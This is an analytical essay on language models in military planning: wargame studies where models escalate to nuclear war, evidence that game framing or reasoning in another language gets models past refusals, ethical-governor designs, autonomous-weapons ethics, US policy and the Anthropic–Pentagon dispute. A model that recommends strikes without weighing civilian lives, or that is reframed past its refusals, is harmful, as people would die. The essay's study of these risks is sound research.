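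Under the game's rules, each action at nuclear levels had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, two by accident and the third because Gemini chose it deliberately. In one of the accidents, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into an attack on cities.

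Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action they did choose, returning all forces to their positions before the crisis, made up about 7% of moves. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. It reached the 450 line in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, with higher stakes, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

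### Rules that reward escalation

The player who chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a player who gained enough territory won the game. Players lost military forces after each clash, but the rules did not count civilian deaths. This scoring put GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage when it was cautious. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, in which it mostly held back, and won six of the eight in which it escalated.

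The briefings also encouraged escalation. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, both players read that an enemy nuclear strike was imminent and that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Another briefing mentioned the taboo on nuclear weapons but added that a government facing annihilation must consider every option. A model that strikes first under these conditions may simply be following its briefing.

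Payne also responds to a related objection, that the Cold War setting primed the models. He argues that the setting cannot have dictated their choices, because the three models behaved very differently with identical briefings. That is a good argument, but all three could still have been more aggressive than in a game that rewarded peace.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which offered no such reward, found much less nuclear use. It put single questions to eight models instead of having them play a game. The research institute CSIS ran the project jointly with Scale AI, a company that has worked on military planning software for the American government. International-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the models gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios they could recommend no escalation, the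 threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

The share of answers in which the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

The 1.9% and Payne's 95% seem to describe different worlds, but the first counts answers and the second counts games. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If p is the chance of nuclear use at each choice and n the number of choices, then:

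share of games with nuclear use = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 1.9% chance of recommending a nuclear strike at each of 31 choices, the chance of at least one strike is about 45%. A 9% chance per choice would raise that to 95%. This is only a rough comparison, because the models and scenarios differed and one strike in a game makes another more likely. But it shows that a model that very rarely recommends a nuclear strike can still produce one in nearly half of long crises if nobody stops it.

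Jensen and colleagues also tested whether wording makes escalation more likely. When they added sentences stating that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often. In scenarios that differed only in the country being advised, seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often for North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences could be strategically appropriate, but the models may also be repeating what people usually write about North Korea.

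### From a move in a game to the value of life

Many people who value human life have fired nuclear missiles in computer games, knowing that nobody would die. The conclusion that a model fails to value life would require evidence that it would make the same choice if it believed the deaths were real.

The evidence is mixed on whether language models act differently when they treat a war as simulated. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences. In a separate test, they said it was purely a simulation with no effect on human lives. Average escalation did not change significantly, though GPT-3.5 may have chosen fewer violent actions in the simulation test. Lamparth and colleagues likewise found that stressing the role-play made no difference. But a model told that the stakes are real may not treat that as true, particularly when the countries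 have obviously invented names such as Purple and Orange.

Newer models do respond to framing in at least one way. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that several of nine models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game, in which two fictional nations compete for a resource called "oranium" and the one with nuclear weapons wins at once if it launches them. Some models also recommended a strike far less often when instructed to reason in Japanese instead of English, although a settled view about the worth of human life should not depend on the language used.

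The refusals suggest that a model's choices in a game are a poor guide to what it would advise if asked directly. They are less reassuring as a safeguard, because military staffs rehearse their plans as games and an officer could get past the refusals without meaning to.

The models' training text is another possible explanation. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, though nobody has tested whether this affects the models. Payne mentions the Cold War literature that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. The clearest sign of imitation comes from GPT-4-Base. In one game, it produced the opening text of *Star Wars* where it should have given its private reasoning, then proposed peace negotiations. That proposal is poor evidence that the model loves peace, and its nuclear strikes are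 nearly as poor evidence that it has contempt for life.

The models' stated reasons are the best evidence for the opposing view. GPT-3.5, playing Red, wrote that a full nuclear attack on Purple would remove a nuclear threat and secure Red's dominance, but did not mention the people who would die. In Payne's tournament, Claude and Gemini usually discussed nuclear use purely as a means to an end, and Gemini threatened to strike population centres. Payne suggests that the human taboo on nuclear use may rest partly on a horror that models do not feel.

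However, anyone who takes these statements at face value must accept those of GPT-5.2 too, which repeatedly confined its strikes to military targets and wrote that it was avoiding population centres. The stated reasons may also not have caused the choices, and Rivera and colleagues say they probably do not predict why a model acted as it did. Payne trusts his models' reasons more because the models had to write their assessments before choosing, but he admits that GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did nothing about it.

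Comparing models with people could settle part of the question, because human players in a wargame face no real stakes either. Payne says Lamparth's study showed that models were significantly more aggressive than experts, but its mixed results don't support a claim that strong. The game in that study also had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether people would have used them. Payne compares his own models with real leaders since 1945, who had good reason to be afraid, rather than with people playing his game. If experts playing by his rules also used nuclear weapons in most games, the rules would be the most likely explanation.

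A more direct experiment would hold the military gain constant and change only the number of civilians a strike would kill. A player that gives weight to their lives should choose the strike less often as that number rises. None of these studies varied the death toll in this way.

The main experiments therefore show that language models' restraint is unreliable, but they do not establish that the models place no value on life. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. This unreliability is worrying whatever its cause, because a strike that resulted from imitation, a badly written briefing or chance would still kill people.

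### Advising a staff and commanding a state

Rivera and colleagues cite a July 2023 Bloomberg report that the Pentagon was testing five language models on military planning in a simulated conflict. An Air Force colonel on the project said the military could deploy the technology "in the very near term". By 2026, Jensen and colleagues described language models as entering defence and national-security work, and the press had reported that Claude was part of Maven during the Iran campaign.

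Rivera and colleagues distinguish between a model that advises people and one with authority to act. The models in their game had that authority, and every choice took effect without human review. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of those decisions, so a model that advises people is the more realistic case. An officer who received the advice "We have it! Let's use it" would reject it.

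Newer models write much more persuasively than older ones. The models Payne tested produced fluent arguments about credibility, alliances and opportunities that would soon pass, like those human strategists make. Such arguments could worsen automation bias, which Rivera and colleagues warn could in effect leave the model in charge. Officers also normally see only one answer. If a model would recommend a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a staff that asks once may get that recommendation without learning that the model usually gives a different one. Asking several times and showing where the answers disagree would be an easy precaution.

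A model's omissions are harder to notice. If a planning model proposed concessions as rarely as Payne's players made them, a commander would still make the decision, but might have to choose from a list of options that included no way to back down. A staff could guard against this by requiring every list to include at least one.

Language models may be more useful for research than for advice during a crisis. Human wargames are slow and expensive, while a model can play thousands of games. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that states could use models to look for ways to avoid accidental escalation, and Payne also sees them as a tool for studying deterrence. A strange result does less harm in a study, because researchers can examine it before anyone acts on it. But the simulated leaders have to differ in the ways real leaders do. The 2024 models played alike whether their players were described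 as pacifists or sociopaths, so a planner could not have used them to learn how a cautious opponent and a reckless one would each respond to a blockade.

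## Whether a machine can weigh a human life

The language models in these war games had no explicit limit on how many civilians they could kill. In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues took the opposite approach with a program called an ethical governor, which checks every attack an armed robot is about to make against a set of rules. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that researchers generally credit Arkin's team with the first working program to reason explicitly about ethics. Arkin later adapted the idea to health care, where it monitored how patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers treated each other.

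### How the ethical governor works

The name comes from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within a safe speed. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out. Its rules are of two kinds. Prohibitions come from the laws of war or from a mission's rules of engagement, such as a ban on attacking a target near a cultural landmark. Obligations come from orders, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". The governor works through these steps:

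1. Confirm that a person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it.
2. Check that the target's identity is certain enough, using a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. Check every prohibition, and stop the attack if it would break one.
4. Check the obligations, and stop the attack if no order requires it.
5. Look for a weapon and a release point that limit harm to civilians, and stop the attack if none is acceptable.

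The robot therefore holds fire unless an order requires it to shoot, and a prohibition always outranks an order.

Arkin's team tested the governor in simulations. In one, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside an area where it was allowed to attack. The governor stopped the attack because a rule protected the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings and approved the attack, although the people in the taxi might die.

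The simulator gave the governor correct facts, and Arkin's team assumed that future sensors would do the same. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers whether they will to be the crucial question, because the governor is useful only if the robot classifies what it sees correctly. If the governor had received the record that listed the Minab school as a naval building, it would have had no reason to apply its rules about protected buildings.

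### One convoy and two weapons

For the fifth step, Arkin's team rated each target's military importance from 1 to 5. Level 1 justified no civilian harm, level 2 low harm, levels 3 and 4 medium harm, and level 5 high harm. The team called these values purely hypothetical. The program starts with the most effective weapon and finds the release point with the lowest expected harm. It tries a less effective weapon only if that harm is too high for the target's level.

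Take a convoy and two weapons, with invented estimates:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 90% | 6 |
| Missile | 50% | 1 |

Suppose the designers count one or two deaths as low harm and three to ten as medium. If an officer rates the convoy at level 2, the bomb's six expected deaths are too many, so the program fires the missile. If he rates it at level 3, the program drops the bomb without evaluating the missile. Raising the rating by one level adds five expected deaths. Such ratings are easy to get wrong. Arkin's team rated their own convoy at level 2, but described its importance as relatively low in one place and moderate in another.

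A designer could compare the two weapons directly instead. Let v be the number of civilian deaths a commander would accept for the certain destruction of the convoy:

value of an attack = v × chance of destroying the convoy − expected civilian deaths

The bomb is then worth 0.9v − 6, the missile 0.5v − 1, and holding fire zero. Holding fire is best if v is below 2, the missile if v is between 2 and 12.5, and the bomb if v is above 12.5.

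A computer can do this arithmetic, and better sensors could improve the estimates in the table, but no sensor can measure v, the rate at which military gain is weighed against civilian deaths. A person has to supply it, whether as a number, as Arkin's grid of levels, or as a preset allowance like the ones Israeli officers described in Gaza. The legal test is looser than this formula, since it forbids only excessive harm, but nobody can judge what is excessive without some such rate. A low rate isn't always the humane choice, because if the convoy is carrying shells to guns that are bombarding a town, letting it pass also leads to deaths.

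### Arkin's case for the machine

Arkin claims that a robot could break the law less often than soldiers do, not that it would behave perfectly. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives several reasons. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait when a target is uncertain. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It can carry sensors that people lack and combine information faster. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the Navy specialists' explanation for the false reports that Flight 655 was descending. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes.

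His evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated civilians, and 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

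The survey supports Arkin's claim that anger leads to abuse. But it measured mistreatment as needlessly damaging property, or hitting or kicking people. It does not give a rate of unlawful killing, which is the rate a robot would have to improve on. And the deaths at Minab and in the Patriot shootdowns resulted from wrong data, which a machine without anger would have had too.

Some causes of war crimes would remain if robots replaced soldiers. Arkin's list of causes includes unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count, and commanders could pass both on to a robot. A commander who wanted to punish a town could also give a robot orders that served that aim, and the robot would obey unless one of its prohibitions applied. This could happen even if, as Arkin writes, motives such as revenge and punishment are alien to artificial intelligence.

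His best argument is that a robot can take risks a soldier can't. Heyns (2013) accepts this argument in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. A frightened soldier may shoot an unknown person on instinct, while a robot could move closer and fire only if that person fired first.

The philosopher Peter Asaro replied in 2012 that a remotely controlled weapon also keeps its operator out of danger, without letting a machine decide whom to kill. He added that if software becomes better than people at recognising civilians, it can advise a person. This reply is strong as long as the radio link works and the person has time to think. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow expected armies to give up human approval because enemies would attack the links and combat would become too fast for people.

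### Whether proportionality can be computed

Asaro's deeper objection to the governor is that the law gives a person the duty to consider the lives each course of action may take, rather than prescribing a calculation. In his view, the person partly determines the value of those lives and of the objective by deliberating. Chess is different because a player never has to interpret its rules.

Heyns adds that lawyers explain proportionality with ideas such as "common sense", "good faith" and what a reasonable commander would do. The value of a target also keeps changing. A bridge may be vital on the morning of an offensive and worthless once the enemy has crossed it, so a value of v that a commander entered earlier that day may no longer be correct.

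*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concludes that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response is proportional. Arkin's governor, for example, looks up its answer in a grid that people filled in. A language model could now write a paragraph weighing the convoy against the taxi, which Arkin's governor could not do. But language models in the nuclear experiments often gave different answers to the same question, so a commander would have little reason to treat any one answer as a judgment.

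*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) varies the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. In some versions, a machine provably cannot meet the standards its supporters set, for example because its goals conflict. But a soldier can't satisfy contradictory demands either, so the problem lies in the standards as much as in machines.

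The best reply to Asaro is that the machine does not have to make this judgment. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from ICRAC, a committee that campaigns for robot arms control, reports the view that commanders remain responsible for proportionality because they decide when to use such weapons and which kinds to use. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) likewise says that weighing a threat against the risks of a response will usually involve human control.

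A commander can make this judgment in advance if he knows roughly what the weapon will encounter, as he might when sending it against a radar station in a desert for the next ten minutes, but not if it will search a city for a day. Heyns accepts that a weapon which only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might meet the legal standard. So the objection is a good reason to limit where and for how long a weapon operates, but not to forbid every autonomous weapon.

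### Who answers for the killing

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would be too much trouble. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal. Sparrow considers three possible culprits and rejects them all:

- The programmers may have warned the buyer of the risk, and they could not predict what the machine would learn.
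- The commander would be taking the punishment for a choice he did not control.
- The machine can't be punished unless it can suffer. If it could suffer in the relevant way, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

A responsibility gap arises when no person can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing. Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers this the least that people owe their enemies, and says the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

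His argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. He accepts that a commander is responsible for an ordinary "fire and forget" weapon, just as he would be for a shell that lands off target. The responsibility gap arises only when machines learn from experience and revise their own aims, so his argument does not cover Arkin's governor, which has fixed rules. Arkin also designed a "responsibility advisor", which explains the robot's task to its operators and commanders and requires them to accept responsibility before the mission. Communications of the ACM reports that the advisor also includes an override.

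Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that even a nearly autonomous robot would not create this gap. Sparrow had compared such robots to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to answer for them. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants are undoubtedly responsible for killings by the children the group abducted and armed in Uganda and neighbouring countries.

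Others look to existing institutions for an answer. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, assigns responsibility through the military chain of command. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points to the legal doctrine of innocent agency, which covers cases such as a woman getting her unwitting son to poison her husband.

But Kony and the poisoner both wanted someone to die. Responsibility is harder to assign when a commander sends out a well-tested robot in good faith and it kills prisoners by accident. Heyns notes that command responsibility traditionally applies only if a commander knew or should have known of a planned crime and failed to prevent it, or did not punish it afterwards.

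Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for some civilian deaths caused by autonomous weapons. They compare a robot to a bridge that collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years. If the engineers built the bridge to the standard that morality requires, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level, nobody is at fault. Engineers would be to blame for a robot that fell short of its tolerance level, public authorities for failing to regulate it, and commanders for using it outside its limits.

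Weapons under full human control already cause deaths for which nobody is held responsible. The Navy's inquiry into Flight 655 found nobody negligent in the deaths of 290 people. Heyns suggests that states could assign responsibility before they use an autonomous weapon, and record every lethal attack for later review. Better recording devices would help, but the law must determine who is responsible for an accident.

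### What makes a risk fair

Simpson and Müller do not think that saving lives overall is enough to justify a new risk. They illustrate this with policies for 20 million people who each face a small risk of death:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Cut the risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Protect most people by endangering a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
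| Protect everyone, but some more than others | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The third policy leads to fewer deaths than the second, but it makes a million people five times less safe for the benefit of everyone else. The fourth is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off than before. Simpson and Müller think using robots in war could resemble the fourth policy. The attacker's soldiers would leave the battlefield and face no risk, and civilians on the other side would face less risk than they do from human soldiers.

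They therefore require that robots pose a lower risk to those civilians than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. They leave open whether robots will meet the first requirement, which they call a deep and difficult question.

The answer depends on how many people die over whole wars rather than in single attacks. Even if each attack kills fewer people, total deaths can rise if attacks become more frequent, as with cheap, precise drones. Heyns thinks this danger is real because the fear of losing soldiers helps keep countries out of wars.

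### Dignity and the right reasons

Heyns also raises an objection that does not depend on the number of deaths. He argues that a person must make the decision to kill and take responsibility for each life lost. In his view, a machine has neither morality nor mortality, so it should not have this power, even over enemy soldiers. *Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014), by the women's peace organisation WILPF, argues that killing by a machine that cannot understand or respect the value of life undermines human dignity. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* treats dignity as the principle underlying the rights to life and to a remedy.

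Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer that a shell or a mine does not understand the value of life either. The comparison with shells holds for a weapon whose user knows what it is likely to hit, because a gunner also chooses a place and a time without choosing each victim. Mines are a better example for the critics. Sparrow thinks mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill, and Heyns says this kind of concern was one reason they were banned.

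It is also unclear what the appeal to dignity adds once a person has made some decision. A bomber crew that destroys a barracks does not consider each sleeping soldier, and the soldiers never learn who decided to kill them. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds shows the man little more respect than leaving the decision to a program would. If dignity requires real deliberation about each death, much of human warfare violates it too. That may well be true, but it would mean that dignity doesn't distinguish killing by machines from killing by people.

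Heyns argues, more practically, that soldiers sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill, while a robot built to meet the legal minimum would spare only those the law protects. Arkin unintentionally supplies some evidence for this. To show how hard it is to make people fight, he cites a US Army study of 400 men in the Second World War, in which only 15% had fired at enemy positions, though 80% had had the opportunity. If the figure is roughly right, some enemy soldiers lived because the men facing them did not shoot. Fear may explain this just as well as mercy, and some of those men's comrades may have died as a result. But a designer could program a robot to spare people whenever it safely can, and those people would probably not mind that it was following a rule rather than acting out of compassion.

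*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* summarises two related arguments by the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser. One is that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a set of rules, which supports Asaro's view of proportionality. The other is that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, because it does not act for reasons at all. If two soldiers shoot the same lawful target, one to stop an attack and the other because he hates the target's religion, the result is the same, but most people would think worse of the second soldier.

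*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both arguments and holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. A simple reply to the argument about reasons is that a machine that cannot have reasons is a tool, so what matters is its users' reasons. A critic could answer that a commander who orders a weapon to attack any armed man has no reason to kill the particular man it attacks, but the same is true of a gunner who shells a trench. The objection is also *pro tanto*, meaning it counts against these weapons but other considerations can outweigh it.

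### If the machine killed fewer civilians

Better technology could answer some of these objections by reducing misidentifications, improving estimates of civilian deaths and perhaps recognising surrender more reliably. It could not determine how many deaths a given military gain justifies, or turn a program's output into a human decision. To test whether the remaining objections are strong enough on their own, suppose that the technology is as good as it can be, and that in the same set of operations soldiers would kill 100 civilians and an autonomous weapon would kill 60.

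Heyns writes that if it is inherently wrong for machines to decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can justify using them. Simpson and Müller would permit the weapon, provided nobody could feasibly make it safer. On these figures, theirs is the better argument, because forty people would die so that a human could make the decision, and most of them would surely have accepted a machine's decision in order to live.

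But the comparison leaves out Asaro's alternative, a person who decides with the help of the same software. If that person would kill 62 civilians, two more would die than if the machine decided alone. Many people would accept those two deaths to keep someone who can refuse an unlawful order, show mercy and explain the decision afterwards. If he would kill 90, because he is too slow or keeps losing his radio link, the 30 extra deaths are much harder to defend. The case for removing the person therefore depends on how much better the machine does than a well-equipped human, rather than a frightened soldier with a rifle.

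The figures also include only civilians. A weapon that never hesitates might kill more enemy soldiers than a human force would need to, and the dignity objection applies to soldiers too.

Nobody has figures like these for a real weapon. Heyns puts the burden of proof on those who want to use such a weapon. The Patriot's record suggests that this burden would be hard to meet, since its makers would have needed hundreds of thousands of test flights to prove it safe for friendly aircraft. Arkin himself wrote that it was too early to tell whether his project would succeed.

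### The Martens clause and public opinion

Critics who believe these weapons are wrong in principle also make a legal argument based on the Martens clause. Under the clause, people in war remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" even where no treaty has a specific rule. The clause is named after a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899 and appears in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and in Additional Protocol I.

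Heyns reads the clause as a ban on weapons that offend the public conscience. On a narrower reading, it only stops a government from arguing that anything is allowed if no treaty forbids it. Distinction and proportionality would then still apply to a new weapon, but public disgust would not make it illegal. The narrower reading fits better with what states have done, since they wrote treaties to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions instead of relying on the clause.

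Opinion polls deserve some weight, because the clause refers to the conscience of the public, not of generals or lawyers. Governments would find it hard to dismiss a large and steady majority against autonomous weapons, including in the countries that build them. Heyns says that people's strong intuitive reactions to these weapons cannot be ignored, and that public opinion can help to bring about restrictions.

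Poll results depend on wording. Far more people would probably object to "robots that decide whom to kill" than to "a weapon that kills 60 civilians instead of 100", though both phrases could describe the same weapon. Many respondents will also picture a film robot rather than a missile-defence battery that has worked this way for decades.

Majority opinion is also not the same as conscience. In the survey of troops in Iraq, well over a third of soldiers and Marines said torture should be allowed to save a comrade or to get important information. Torture would be no more acceptable if two thirds had said so. A poll would be better evidence of conscience if it told people how many deaths to expect, let them choose a person assisted by software, and included those who live where armies would use the weapons.

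## The United States rule on human judgment and the dispute with Anthropic

Governments can limit autonomous weapons without waiting for a treaty or for public opinion. The US Department of Defense set its own rule in November 2012 with Directive 3000.09, an internal order that it revised in January 2023. In early 2026 the department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, had a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic wanted to keep limits on military use in its contract, including one on fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk.

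### What counts as appropriate judgment

The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress, quotes a 2018 government paper that calls the word flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

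The rule requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with care and within the law of war. They do not have to control it by hand or approve each target. An officer could therefore send a drone to attack armoured vehicles in one valley for the next hour and let the drone select the vehicles. American policy does not ban such weapons, although some news reports have said that it does.

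Some flexibility makes sense, since a battery that shoots at ballistic missiles and a drone that searches a city need different rules. But when the standard has no minimum, an outsider can't easily show that a commander used too little judgment. Even when a weapon allows people to exercise judgment, its operator can approve everything on the screen.

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. That last exclusion probably covers decision-support software such as Maven, which helped to produce the target list that included the school in Minab.

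### The senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military can use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

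Before development, officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment and takes account of the risk to people and things that are not targets. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for input. Before the weapon enters service, officials check the test results, the training and a full legal review. A modified weapon needs new approval if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures have changed substantially.

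Four kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and fire only at equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming

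The exemption for defending bases suits missile defence, where a crew may have only seconds to react. But a crewed aircraft presumably counts as an equipment target, so the exemption would also cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, like the one that killed Lieutenant White in 2003. Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's rules on testing and displays.

A drone that only follows a target its pilot has marked is exempt too. If the drone can also find its own targets, it needs the review, even if its crew plans to use that setting rarely. Commanders need approval before using an exempt weapon in a new way that the exemption doesn't cover.

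The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the separate rules on testing and human judgment. Under a provision that the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, the secretary must tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason for it, its expected duration and a description of the weapon. The department must also send Congress a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

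The public learns much less. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, which the department had introduced seven years earlier. A defence official who was asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since said he could not comment on individual weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether the review is strict without knowing the number of applications and refusals. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) reports that experts saw the longer 2023 text as encouragement to developers, because it clarified an obscure process without banning anything.

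### Testing against failure and interference

The directive defines failure broadly, to include software errors, human error, jamming, decoys, false signals and situations that nobody anticipated. Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, check that outsiders can't tamper with it, and test it again after software changes. Operators need displays they can readily understand, with clear information about the state of the system. The sailors on the USS Gettysburg lacked this information and did not know that their IFF equipment had failed.

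The rule sets no figure for how reliable a weapon must be. The under secretary for research oversees the setting of minimum thresholds, which could differ between weapons. A single figure for all weapons would make little sense, but without any published figure it is hard to know how much evidence the reviewers demand.

This testing is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a weapon strikes people or objects that its commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition becomes ambiguous when the data are wrong, as in the Minab strike, whose planners meant to hit that building but did not mean to hit a school. A missile that flies accurately to the wrong coordinates could pass every test of the missile itself. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, reviewers must confirm that someone will monitor changes in its data inputs and surroundings, which could catch a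 stale record if the monitoring is done.

In October 2026 GAO, Congress's auditors, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The office that helps teach staff these principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

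GAO examined a 2021 memorandum rather than the directive, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's responsible AI strategy, so the staff shortage could affect weapons too.

### The order to rewrite the directive

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. It does not mention human judgment over the use of force, so Hegseth could keep, strengthen or drop the directive's wording on it. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the update could bring a major change in autonomous weapons policy.

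The deadline fell in early September. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as the rule. It is unclear whether the department has since replaced it. A law requires Hegseth to notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, but does not require him to tell the public.

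In April the military approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets, which it has not published. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a planned move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which AI starts it and a person monitors. The doctrine says the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing present practice and the doctrine concerns future wars, so the two statements can both be true.

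### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's objection

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits. For weapons, it argued mainly that current models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous ones. The Pentagon's main objection was that a supplier may not set military policy.

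There is good evidence that language models are unreliable. For example, they gave inconsistent answers to Jensen and colleagues' questions about escalation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told a congressional commission in September that small changes in the input to such systems can substantially change their output. Both points are reasons to demand thorough testing before use, though neither shows how well a model would recognise a tank.

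If Anthropic is right, the directive's tests should keep Claude out of fully autonomous weapons. A contractual limit would then restrict the Pentagon little further, but it would matter a great deal if the tests missed a fault or a later directive weakened them.

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers under them, not a company, answer for how the country fights. This argument does not depend on how reliable the models are. The June memorandum instructs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary of a later ruling, describes the department's fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

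This is a strong argument against a supplier that can switch off its product during a war. It is weaker against a limit that both sides know about before they sign, because the government can refuse the terms and buy something else. A refusal trained into the model falls between the two, because an officer may discover it only when he needs an answer.

A commander may see a refusal as a malfunction even if Anthropic sees it as a safeguard. The directive also requires weapons to stop in some circumstances, such as when they can't stay within the area their commander intended. The government therefore accepts that a machine should sometimes stop, but insists on setting the conditions itself.

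### Two laws and two rulings

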